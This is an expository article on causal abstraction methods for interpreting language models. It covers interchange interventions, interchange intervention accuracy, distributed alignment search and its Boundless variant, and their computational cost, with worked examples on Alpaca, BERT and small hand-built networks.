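# Causal abstraction in large instruction-tuned language models

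## Testing an algorithm against a network by intervention

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. It holds when matching interventions on the two models always have matching effects. In research on neural networks, the detailed model is the network, and the simple model is an algorithm that a person can follow, with a few named variables. To test whether the network carries out the algorithm, researchers swap parts of the network's internal state between two inputs and compare the resulting output with the output the algorithm predicts for the same swap.

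For some years, researchers ran this test only on small networks trained for a single task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, then applied it to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

A language model like Alpaca receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every token position from the vectors the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Alpaca has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. The network uses the hidden state at the top layer and last position to compute a score for every possible next token.

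Alpaca is also an instruction-tuned model. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then instruction-tune it by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Users can then give it tasks in ordinary English. An experimenter can therefore study the procedure Alpaca already uses to solve a problem, without first training it on that problem.

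### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with a network's weights can account for every output as a long chain of arithmetic. This account is complete but does not explain the principle at work. A record of inputs and outputs is easy to read but does not show the steps in between. Researchers want an explanation between these two, at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level.

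Writing a claim at that level as a causal model makes it precise. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Some variables are inputs, some are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. An intervention on a variable replaces its mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This can change the values of downstream variables but not upstream ones.

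*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program or algorithm can take this form. A neural network can too, with each number in each hidden state as a variable and the arithmetic that computes it from the layer below as its mechanism. The causal reading is quite literal here, because researchers can set any of these numbers to any value and let the rest of the computation run. They can also measure everything and repeat the intervention exactly, whereas people who study the climate or an economy mostly have to infer the effects of interventions they cannot carry out.

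### One task and two algorithms

Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca a task simple enough to have several exact solutions. The prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 2.00 and 6.00 dollars, and otherwise no, then gives an amount. The correct output is a single token, Yes or No.

One algorithm for this task checks the bounds. It has an intermediate variable, "above the lower bound", which is true or false, and its output mechanism combines that variable with a comparison between the amount and the upper bound. A rival algorithm works from the middle of the bracket. It computes the midpoint of the two bounds, takes the distance from the amount to the midpoint, and outputs Yes if the distance is at most half the width of the bracket. The boundary algorithm and the midpoint algorithm agree on every input, because for an amount A and bounds L and U,

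|A − (L + U)/2| ≤ (U − L)/2 exactly when L ≤ A ≤ U.

No collection of prompts and answers, however large, can favour one of them over the other.

An interchange intervention can test whether a network implements an algorithm. It runs the network on a base input, but replaces one internal value with the value it has on a source input. For example, the base input might have the bracket 2.00 to 6.00 and the amount 1.00, so the correct output is No. The source input might have the bracket 3.00 to 8.00 and the amount 5.00, so the correct output is Yes.

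The boundary and midpoint algorithms give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, but they can give different outputs when a value from one run is copied into another. In the boundary algorithm, "above the lower bound" is false on the base input and true on the source input. Copying "true" into the base run leaves only the upper bound to check, and since 1.00 is below 6.00, the output changes to Yes. In the midpoint algorithm, the midpoint is 4.00 on the base input and 5.50 on the source input. Copying 5.50 into the base run leaves the half-width at 2.00, which in effect shifts the bracket to 3.50–7.50. The amount 1.00 is still outside the bracket, so the output stays No.

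The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, replaces the hidden state at the same place with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. On large models, experimenters usually copy only a subspace (some of the directions in the hidden state), which they learn using distributed alignment search (DAS). An output of Yes fits the boundary algorithm and contradicts the midpoint algorithm as an account of what that place stores. An output of No fits the midpoint algorithm, but the network would also output No if the copied numbers had no effect, so the scoring has to allow for that.

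Other intervention methods overwrite a hidden state with zeros or with an average over many inputs. Wu and colleagues consider these methods less general. Replacing a hidden state with zeros can show that it matters to the output. Copying in a value from a known source input tests more, because researchers can then check whether the network produces the specific new output that the algorithm predicts.

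### What a probe leaves open

An older way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from hidden states. For the price task, one could collect hidden states from thousands of prompts, label each by whether the amount exceeds the lower bound, and train a probe on the labeled states. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the hidden states contain enough information to recover the variable, but the later layers may not use that information to compute the answer.

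*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. It adds three numbers x, y and z, using three hidden units that hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the unit with the full sum and gives the other two a weight of zero, so the x + y unit has no effect on the output. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the x + y unit still recovers the partial sum without error, which might suggest that the network adds x and y first and then z.

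The experimenter now uses (4, 5, 6) as the source input and copies its partial sum, 9, into the base run. If the network adds in two steps, it should output 9 + 3 = 12. It still outputs 6, because nothing downstream depends on the changed unit.

The same gap appears in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained many quantifiers and negations, and BERT reached 88% accuracy on them. The researchers then looked for an intermediate variable from a logical algorithm for the task. This variable was the relation between the objects of the two sentences, including any adjectives but not quantifiers (for example, between "odd idea" and "idea"). Probes, which show where information is available, recovered this relation from nearly all the hidden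 states examined, even after a standard correction for what a probe can learn by itself. Interchange interventions, which help locate where the network uses the information, succeeded at only a few places, with the best results in BERT's fourth layer.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

A few successful swaps suggest that the network implements the algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction sets the standard for complete success. The definition comes from the question, which applies to scientific models in general, of when a detailed causal model and a coarse one describe the same system.

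*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their trials gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, and a diet can raise the total by raising either one. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on heart disease unless we specify how it is raised, so the total cannot serve as a variable in a coarse model of the disease.

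Under Rubenstein and colleagues' condition, a coarse model is sound if two procedures give the same result for every intervention under consideration. One is to intervene on the detailed model, run it, and translate the result into coarse variables. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the coarse model.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) found this condition too lenient because it lets the modeller choose the interventions and how they match across the two models. If the only intervention allowed on two unrelated models is doing nothing, and the background conditions are held fixed, each model qualifies as an abstraction of the other. They addressed this by using the translation of states to determine which interventions match, and by requiring every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state.

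They also defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which the detailed variables fall into separate clusters and each coarse variable summarises one cluster. Any detailed variables that belong to no coarse variable are left out of the description. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that without such clusters, the translation from a network's states to an algorithm's states can be so entangled that it offers little insight into the network.

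Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in their 2021 paper. The high-level model is the algorithm, written as a causal model. An alignment pairs each of its variables with the part of the network thought to store it, and translates the numbers in that part into the variable's values. In the price task, the translation is obvious for the input and the output. The tokens for 2.00 represent a lower bound of 2.00, and the output is Yes if the score for the Yes token exceeds the score for No. The open question is which hidden state, or which part of one, corresponds to the variable "above the lower bound".

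The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under a given alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that sets an aligned part I to a value i,

τ( N[I ← i](x) ) = H[τ(I ← i)]( τ(x) ).

Here N is the network, H is the high-level model, and τ is the translation. On the left side, we intervene on N, run it, and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the intervention, then run H.

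The definition also requires a translation of intermediate variables, and nobody can tell by inspection which lists of 4,096 numbers mean "above the lower bound". Interchange interventions avoid this problem. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues assign a hidden state that arises on some input the value that the high-level variable has on that input. The hidden state from the source input above counts as "true" because 5.00 is above 3.00.

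The construction translates only hidden states that some input produces, so the test covers swaps between real inputs but no other settings of the network. If two inputs produce the same hidden state but give the high-level variable different values, no consistent translation exists, and abstraction fails under that alignment.

For a tiny task, one can check the definition in full. Geiger and colleagues do this for a hand-built network that receives two pairs of shapes and determines whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input, and 531,441 combinations with two source inputs. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

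The price task has too many possible inputs for such a check. If amounts are in whole cents from 0.00 to 9.99 and brackets are 2.50 to 7.50 wide, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, there are about 250 million inputs and about 6 × 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of inputs.

A failed test counts only against the alignment under test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network that computes logical AND from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

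h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), so the network gives the correct output for every input. Suppose h₁ stores the first input's truth value and h₂ the second's. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input, we copy the value of h₁ from the source run into the base run. The algorithm predicts "true AND true", which is true. In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the output is false.

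But the same network passes every swap if we describe its two hidden units along axes rotated by 20 degrees, because each new coordinate then equals one of the inputs. The earlier swaps therefore failed because the alignment was wrong, even though the AND algorithm was right. Earlier theory required each high-level variable to have its own neurons. The version in *Causal Abstraction* allows several variables to share the same neurons, as they do here.

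### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction is rare outside small or hand-built examples. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) consider this normal in science. For example, the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful. An approximate abstraction needs a measure of how far the network and the algorithm diverge, and several exist. Beckers and colleagues use the largest divergence over all interventions, so the single worst intervention determines the score. In the BERT experiments, Geiger and colleagues instead looked for the largest set of sentences within which every swap succeeded, and reported its size as a share of 1,000 sampled sentences.

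The measure in general use for Alpaca and its successors is a plain average. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced, is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b, s) = H(b, s) ].

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, and H(b, s) is the high-level model's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. In principle the average covers every possible pair, but for a task the size of the price task, experimenters estimate it from a sample.

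The table shows the formula applied to six pairs from the price task. The last column gives an imaginary network's outputs after a swap at one fixed place.

| Pair | Base input (correct output) | Source input (correct output) | Boundary algorithm predicts | Midpoint algorithm predicts | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00–6.00, amount 1.00 (No) | 3.00–8.00, amount 5.00 (Yes) | Yes | No | Yes |
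| 2 | 3.00–8.00, amount 5.00 (Yes) | 2.00–6.00, amount 1.00 (No) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2.00–6.00, amount 1.00 (No) | 3.00–8.00, amount 9.00 (No) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 2.00–6.00, amount 7.00 (No) | 3.00–8.00, amount 5.00 (Yes) | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | 2.00–6.00, amount 4.00 (Yes) | 3.00–8.00, amount 5.00 (Yes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 3.00–8.00, amount 9.00 (No) | 2.00–6.00, amount 4.00 (Yes) | No | No | No |

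The network matches the boundary algorithm on every pair except pair 2, which gives an IIA of 5/6, or 0.83. It matches the midpoint algorithm only on pairs 2, 5 and 6, which gives an IIA of 0.50. Both algorithms would fail under a worst-case measure because each has at least one mismatch.

These figures mean little without a chance baseline. Suppose the experimenter had picked a place that plays no part in the task, so that every swap leaves the network's output unchanged: No, Yes, No, No, Yes, No. The boundary algorithm then scores 3/6, and the midpoint algorithm scores 5/6, or 0.83, the same score the boundary algorithm got at a place that does play a part. The midpoint algorithm scores this high because copying the midpoint changes the predicted output in only one of the six pairs, so the unchanged output matches the prediction in the other five.

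Wu and colleagues estimated the baseline for Alpaca by swapping along random directions of the hidden state instead of learned ones. The IIA was about 0.50 for the boundary algorithm and about 0.60 for the midpoint algorithm, a difference they attribute to how often the intervention flips the correct answer. An IIA of 0.60 is therefore slight evidence for the boundary algorithm but no evidence for the midpoint algorithm.

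IIA usually has a ceiling below 1 as well. Both algorithms solve the task perfectly but Alpaca makes mistakes, so even a network that follows the right algorithm most of the time will produce some outputs that differ from the algorithm's predictions. Wu and colleagues therefore shade their maps of IIA on a scale from the random baseline to the network's accuracy on the task.

The choice of pairs also determines which rival explanations a high score can rule out. For example, a place late in the network might store the finished answer, Yes or No. A swap there makes the network output the source input's answer. On pairs 1, 2 and 5, the boundary algorithm predicts the same answer, so a test using only such pairs would yield an IIA of 1 even though the place does not store the variable being tested.

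Pair 3 reveals the mistake. The correct answer is No for both inputs, since 1.00 is below the bracket 2.00–6.00 and 9.00 is above the bracket 3.00–8.00. But 9.00 is above its lower bound, and copying that fact into the base run should change the output to Yes, because 1.00 is below its own upper bound. Copying a stored answer would leave the output at No.

In the BERT experiments, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only over pairs for which the algorithm predicts a changed output, which they call impactful. This prevents locations that have no effect on the output from getting credit when the algorithm predicts no change. But it also excludes pairs like 4 and 6, where the boundary algorithm predicts no change and intervening on a stored answer would wrongly change the output from No to Yes. A sample that includes pairs with and without a predicted change tests more than a sample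 with only one kind.

If each input serves as its own source, the swap changes nothing inside the network, and IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy. The boundary and midpoint algorithms always tie on that measure.

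## Learning where a variable is stored

Interchange intervention accuracy scores a proposed alignment, but an experimenter still has to find a good one. For Alpaca, this means deciding which layer, token position and part of the hidden state might store the variable "above the lower bound". An experimenter can try the layers and positions in turn, but a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has more than 10¹²⁰⁰ subsets, which is too many to test, and the variable may not match any of them.

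### Variables that span several neurons

A neuron here means one number in a hidden state. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAVEL* that neurons are usually polysemantic, meaning that one neuron helps to represent several concepts. For example, the hidden state for "Paris" has to represent the city's continent, country and language, and the same neurons can contribute to all three. This counts against the simplest hypothesis, that each variable has its own neurons. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1986 that the interpretable units of a network are patterns across neurons. Geometrically, such a pattern is a direction along which the values of several neurons change together in fixed proportion.

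A two-neuron example shows why this matters for swaps. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) on the base input and (2, 3) on the source input, and the network stores the variable along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Later layers read the variable from the sum of the two neurons (dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of 1). The perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, tracks the difference between the neurons and may store something else, which the swap should not change.

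The base state has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1. The source state has a sum of 5 and a difference of −1. A correct swap takes the sum from the source and keeps the difference from the base, which gives (3, 2). Copying only the first neuron gives (2, 0), with a sum of 2, and copying only the second gives (1, 3), with a sum of 4. Whole-state patching, which copies the entire hidden state, gives (2, 3), which has the right sum but the source's difference. As with the AND network, swapping single neurons fails even though the hidden state stores the sum.

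Geiger and colleagues call a swap along chosen directions a distributed interchange intervention. For a hidden state of d numbers and a subspace of k dimensions, the new state is

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Here h_b is the base state, h_s is the source state, and P is a table of numbers with d rows and k columns. Each column is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. Multiplying h_s − h_b by Pᵀ gives the difference between the two states along each direction, and multiplying by P turns those k differences back into a change to all d neurons. In the example, h_s − h_b is (1, 3), and the difference along the chosen direction is 4/√2. This converts back to a change of (2, 2), and adding it to the base state (1, 0) gives (3, 2).

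The formula also covers simpler interventions. If k equals d, it copies the whole state. If each column of P has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it copies individual neurons, which is why *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many neuron swaps as the special case with no rotation. If k equals 1, it copies the state's position along a single line. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses this one-dimensional form to look for a variable that records whether a sentence has a fronted word such as "what", whose usual place later in the sentence is empty.

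### Distributed alignment search

In the two-neuron example, we assumed that we already knew the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent measures an error, works out how each adjustable number affects it, and changes all of those numbers slightly to reduce it.

1. The experimenter chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
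2. The network runs on a base input and a source input, and a rotation matrix R, random at the start, re-expresses the two hidden states at that place in new coordinates.
3. The first k coordinates of the base state take their values from the source state, and the rest keep their own.
4. The inverse rotation converts the result back into an ordinary hidden state, and the remaining layers compute an output from it.
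5. The high-level model makes the matching swap and supplies the output that the network should have produced.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to make that output more probable, and the loop returns to step 2 with new pairs of inputs.

R is an orthogonal matrix, so it can rotate the axes but preserves lengths and angles. The columns of P are the k directions that R maps to the first k coordinates. Huang and colleagues learn only those k directions, which gives the same swap with less computation.

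The search determines a subspace but not a unique set of axes within it. Rotating the k directions within the subspace changes P to PQ for some orthogonal matrix Q, but (PQ)(PQ)ᵀ still equals PPᵀ, so the swap is the same. Two successful searches can therefore return different matrices for the same subspace, and a single learned coordinate may not mean anything by itself.

Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly. IIA does not, because it only counts matches, and a slight turn of the axes usually changes no output. DAS instead minimises the cross-entropy

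L(R) = −(1/n) Σ log p_R( H(b, s) ).

The sum and H(b, s) are the same as in the formula for IIA, and p_R is the probability the network gives the output H(b, s) after its own swap under the rotation R. A pair adds 1.61 to the sum if the network gives the predicted output a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9. After training, the experimenter can calculate IIA on new pairs.

The labels in this procedure come from the high-level model. In the price task, Wu and colleagues label each pair of inputs with the algorithm's output after the swap, so a pair like pair 3 in the earlier table is labeled Yes although the correct answer to each input is No. DAS learns from these labels, so unlike a probe, it doesn't need labels that give the variable's value for each hidden state.

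The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed during the search. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes training as adjusting only the alignment's parameters. The network therefore cannot learn the proposed algorithm during the search. However, the objective rewards any subspace that produces the right output when swapped, whether or not the network relies on that subspace for ordinary inputs.

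The choice of training pairs matters as well. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) reports a search for a subspace that marks a phrase as metaphorical or literal. The researchers first used whole-state patching to find the token position with the strongest effect, and ran DAS only there. During training, they copied the subspace's values from literal prompts into metaphorical ones on even steps and the reverse on odd steps, so a subspace that pushed every prompt toward the answer "literal" would have failed half the steps.

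DAS can also miss a variable that the network stores. Gradient descent can settle on a local optimum, so the result depends on the random starting rotation. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both ran each search from three random starts and reported the best result. The variable might also lie on a curved surface that no rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues' theory allows any invertible map in place of the rotation, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods.

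### The hierarchical-equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on the same task as the hand-built network with shapes, judging whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. This time they trained the network and did not know in advance how it would solve the task. It had three layers, with 16 or 32 neurons in each, and received every object as a random vector. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered every test input correctly, even though all the test vectors were new to it.

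They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first has two intermediate variables, one recording whether the left pair matches and the other whether the right pair matches. The second has only the variable for the left pair. The third stores the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons to the final step. For each model, they trained rotations on 640,000 examples.

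They also ran two tests limited to individual neurons. The first searched over blocks of adjacent neurons and kept the best. The second replaced the rotation DAS had learned with the nearest alignment in which every coordinate is a single neuron. The table gives the best IIA in the network's first layer. The datasets had equal numbers of true and false labels, so chance is about 0.50.

| High-level model | DAS | Search over blocks of neurons | Nearest alignment to single neurons |
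|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right pairs match | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network computes both comparisons in its first layer, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. The high score for the left pair alone is expected, since a network that stores both comparisons also stores that one. The best DAS score for the two-variable model falls to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, which is consistent with the network having combined the comparisons into an answer by then.

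The score of 1.00 came from a 16-neuron layer with eight dimensions for each variable, so the two subspaces together filled the whole hidden state. Smaller subspaces did almost as well, scoring 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 0.88 with one. These scores were measured on the training pairs, though a rotation of 16 coordinates has little capacity to memorise 640,000 examples. The search over neurons was not exhaustive. It scored 0.60 on the two-variable model, where another neuron-by-neuron alignment scored 0.73, so a better set of neurons may exist.

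The subspace for the left pair could have passed the same swaps by holding the two objects, if later layers compared them. To test this, the researchers froze the learned rotation and trained another one within the subspace to find the identity of the first object. IIA stayed at 0.50 to 0.51, so the subspace appears to store whether the objects match but not which objects they are.

The same check had a different result for a language model. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second. The sentences differed in one word, and one of the two words was more general than the other, such as "car" and "taxi". About half the pairs contained a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9 for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether one word entails the other. But a further rotation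 within the entailment subspace found the identities of the two words with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT apparently stored the pair of words there and not the relation between them, a difference that the IIA of 1.00 did not reveal.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. The search could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network has many more directions to search.

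### Learning the size of the subspace

In DAS, the experimenter chooses k. If k is too small, part of the variable's base value survives the swap, and if k is too large, the swap may carry other information with it. Testing every value of k for a hidden state of 1,024 numbers would in principle take 1,024 runs of DAS. Wu and colleagues warn that trying only a few values risks missing real structure. Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns k and the rotation together.

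The rotated coordinates have a fixed order from 1 to d, and the variable occupies those between a lower boundary l and an upper boundary u. A boundary at a whole number would give gradient descent nothing to work with, since a slight move would either change nothing or add an entire coordinate. Boundless DAS therefore lets boundaries take any value between 0 and d and gives each coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

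m_i = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number β is called the temperature, and it sets how gradual the boundaries are. The list of weights is a mask, m, and the swap becomes a blend of the two states:

h′ = R⁻¹[ (1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s ],

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 400 and the temperature is 50. Coordinate 200 then has a weight of 0.96, coordinate 390 a weight of 0.55, and coordinate 450, outside the boundaries, a weight of 0.27. If coordinate 390 is 2 in the base state and 6 in the source state, the blend sets it to 4.2. Because coordinates on both sides of the boundary at 400 affect the output, the gradient shows which way to move it. At a temperature of 0.1, the three weights are almost exactly 1, 1 and 0.

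Wu and colleagues lower the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training, so the blend gradually turns into a true swap. For evaluation they round each mask weight to 0 or 1, so the IIA they report comes from an ordinary distributed interchange intervention. When the high-level model has several variables, the upper boundary of one is the lower boundary of the next, which prevents overlap. In the Alpaca experiments they also require all variables to have subspaces of equal size.

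The researchers examined 100 of their searches on Alpaca to see what subspace sizes the method learned. In some, the boundaries closed until the subspace had zero dimensions, which they interpret as finding no significant causal role at that location. In the others, the subspace for each variable settled at 5–10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, and IIA held steady as the subspace shrank.

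However, a subspace that stays open does not always work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic, in two versions of a model from different stages of training. Boundless DAS selected 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions, about half the hidden state. On new problems, swapping these subspaces produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. The search cannot show whether the carry is at another place, is in a form that no rotation isolates, or is not something the model computes as a separate variable.

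### Selecting from existing features

Desiderata-based masking uses the same kind of supervision, but instead of learning new directions, it learns which features to swap from a fixed list. The name comes from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, in which Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) searched LLaMA-13B, a pretrained language model with 13 billion parameters, for the parts that look up the value of a variable. Their prompts assigned a value to x and asked for the result of an arithmetic expression containing x. The candidate components were 1,600 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and 40 MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

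A desideratum describes what a swap should do through a set of examples, each with an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target output. Davies and colleagues used two desiderata. If the alternate prompt has a different value for x, the answer should change to the alternate's answer. If the alternate prompt has a different operation, such as subtraction in place of addition, the answer should stay the same, because looking up x does not depend on the operation. They gave every component a weight between 0 and 1, which blended its original and alternate values, and trained the weights to meet both desiderata. A penalty kept the number of swapped components low, and they rounded the weights at the end.

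The search selected nine attention heads and one MLP. On test prompts, swapping them changed the answer in 84% of the cases where it should change and preserved it in 82% of the cases where it should stay the same. When the search did not require some answers to stay the same, it selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, for which these figures were 93% and 11%. Davies and colleagues suggest that these MLPs write the final result of the calculation, so swapping them replaces the whole answer and not just x.

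Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, apply the idea within a single hidden state. Their features are either neurons or directions that another method has found without using the high-level model. One such method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features out of a very large set. They use the abbreviation DBM for desiderata-based masking, but it also stands for differential binary masking, the technique used to train the mask. In Huang and colleagues' description of this technique for neurons, each neuron has a learned weight, a sigmoid with an annealed temperature pushes that weight toward 0 or 1, and a penalty discourages large masks.

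In the two-neuron example, a mask over neurons can produce only (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 3) once its weights are 0 or 1. A mask can reach (3, 2) only if its features already include the direction (1, 1)/√2. DAS can construct that direction because it adjusts the directions themselves. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) runs both methods in the same set of tests, with a learned score for each feature in the mask and a learned subspace in DAS. When the methods are trained on several tasks at once, the mask needs a penalty to keep it small, while DAS has no such penalty.

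## What the search costs on a large model

One search with Boundless DAS took Wu and colleagues about 1.5 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). All their experiments on Alpaca took about two weeks on 16 of these GPUs. The total computation for such a study depends on how many subspace sizes the experimenter has to try, how much computation each search needs, and how many layers, token positions, algorithms and random starts the study covers. People also have to think up the algorithms and build the pairs of inputs.

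### Choosing part of a hidden state

DAS would need 4,096 searches to try every number of dimensions, k, at one layer and position of Alpaca, while Boundless DAS needs only one search. At 1.5 hours per search, the DAS searches would take 256 days on one GPU.

Wu and colleagues describe this as reducing the number of searches from O(n × m) to O(m), where n is the number of dimensions in the hidden state and m is the number of high-level variables. O notation shows how a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors. For two variables in Alpaca, whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, n × m is 8,192 and m is 2. The formula may understate the reduction because it counts each variable's possible sizes separately. Two variables that share the hidden state have about 8.4 million possible combinations of sizes.

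However, the formula leaves out the arithmetic inside each search. Boundless DAS trains a rotation of the whole hidden state, so doubling n makes the rotation matrix four times as large. The formula also leaves out the numbers of layers, positions and random starts, which multiply the computation for both methods.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could find the best set of neurons without trying every subset. They study multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks of the same kind as the MLP blocks in a language model. One of their problems closely resembles an interchange intervention. Given one source input, several base inputs and a limit k, the task is to find at most k neurons whose source values, copied into each base run, make the network give the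 source input's output every time.

They prove that this problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow and k is small, and approximating the smallest set is also hard.

The problem becomes easy if the set can be any size and only one of its neurons has to be indispensable. An experimenter can add neurons to the swap one at a time until every base input produces the source input's output. Removing the last neuron added then breaks the result, though many of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues give this as one reason why a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time, produces interesting results in some cases. The method suits this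 easier problem, and they think this also helps explain why its results often include superfluous components and vary widely between tasks.

These theorems describe the worst case, so searches on trained networks could be easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The theorems also concern sets of neurons, whereas DAS searches over subspaces. DAS finishes in a practical time partly because it does not guarantee finding the best alignment.

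### The computation in one search

Each training pair needs a forward pass on the source input, another on the base input with the swap, and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Since the network's weights stay fixed, the experimenter does not have to compute or store updates for 7 billion parameters. The backward pass can stop at the layer of the swap, so it is much shorter for a search at layer 30 than for one at layer 0.

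Wu and colleagues went through 20,000 training pairs three times, in batches of 64. These 60,000 swaps take about 120,000 forward passes and 60,000 backward passes, and they yield roughly 940 updates of the rotation.

The rotation has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million, which is about 0.24% of the number of parameters in Alpaca. But it costs more to train than an ordinary matrix of that size because it has to stay orthogonal. If gradient descent changed the entries freely, the matrix would soon stretch and skew the hidden state. A standard solution is to train another matrix, A, whose transpose Aᵀ equals −A, and compute the rotation as its matrix exponential:

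R = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

R = exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In two dimensions, A has one free number, the angle of rotation. In 4,096 dimensions, computing the exponential takes repeated multiplications of full matrices, and Wu and colleagues note that the software has to keep several copies of the matrix in memory.

The table shows how this grows with the number of dimensions, d. BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The last column gives the amount of arithmetic needed to multiply two full d × d matrices, relative to Alpaca.

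| State to align | Dimensions | Entries in a full rotation | Entries in a 128-dimensional subspace | Relative arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one position | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 0.52 million | 1 |
| BLOOM, one position | 14,336 | 205.5 million | 1.8 million | 43 |
| Alpaca, ten positions joined | 40,960 | 1.68 billion | 5.2 million | 1,000 |

Wu and colleagues think the search is possible on BLOOM if the model is split across several GPUs and the rotation fits on one. Alpaca is far smaller, but joining ten of its positions would need more memory than an A100 has.

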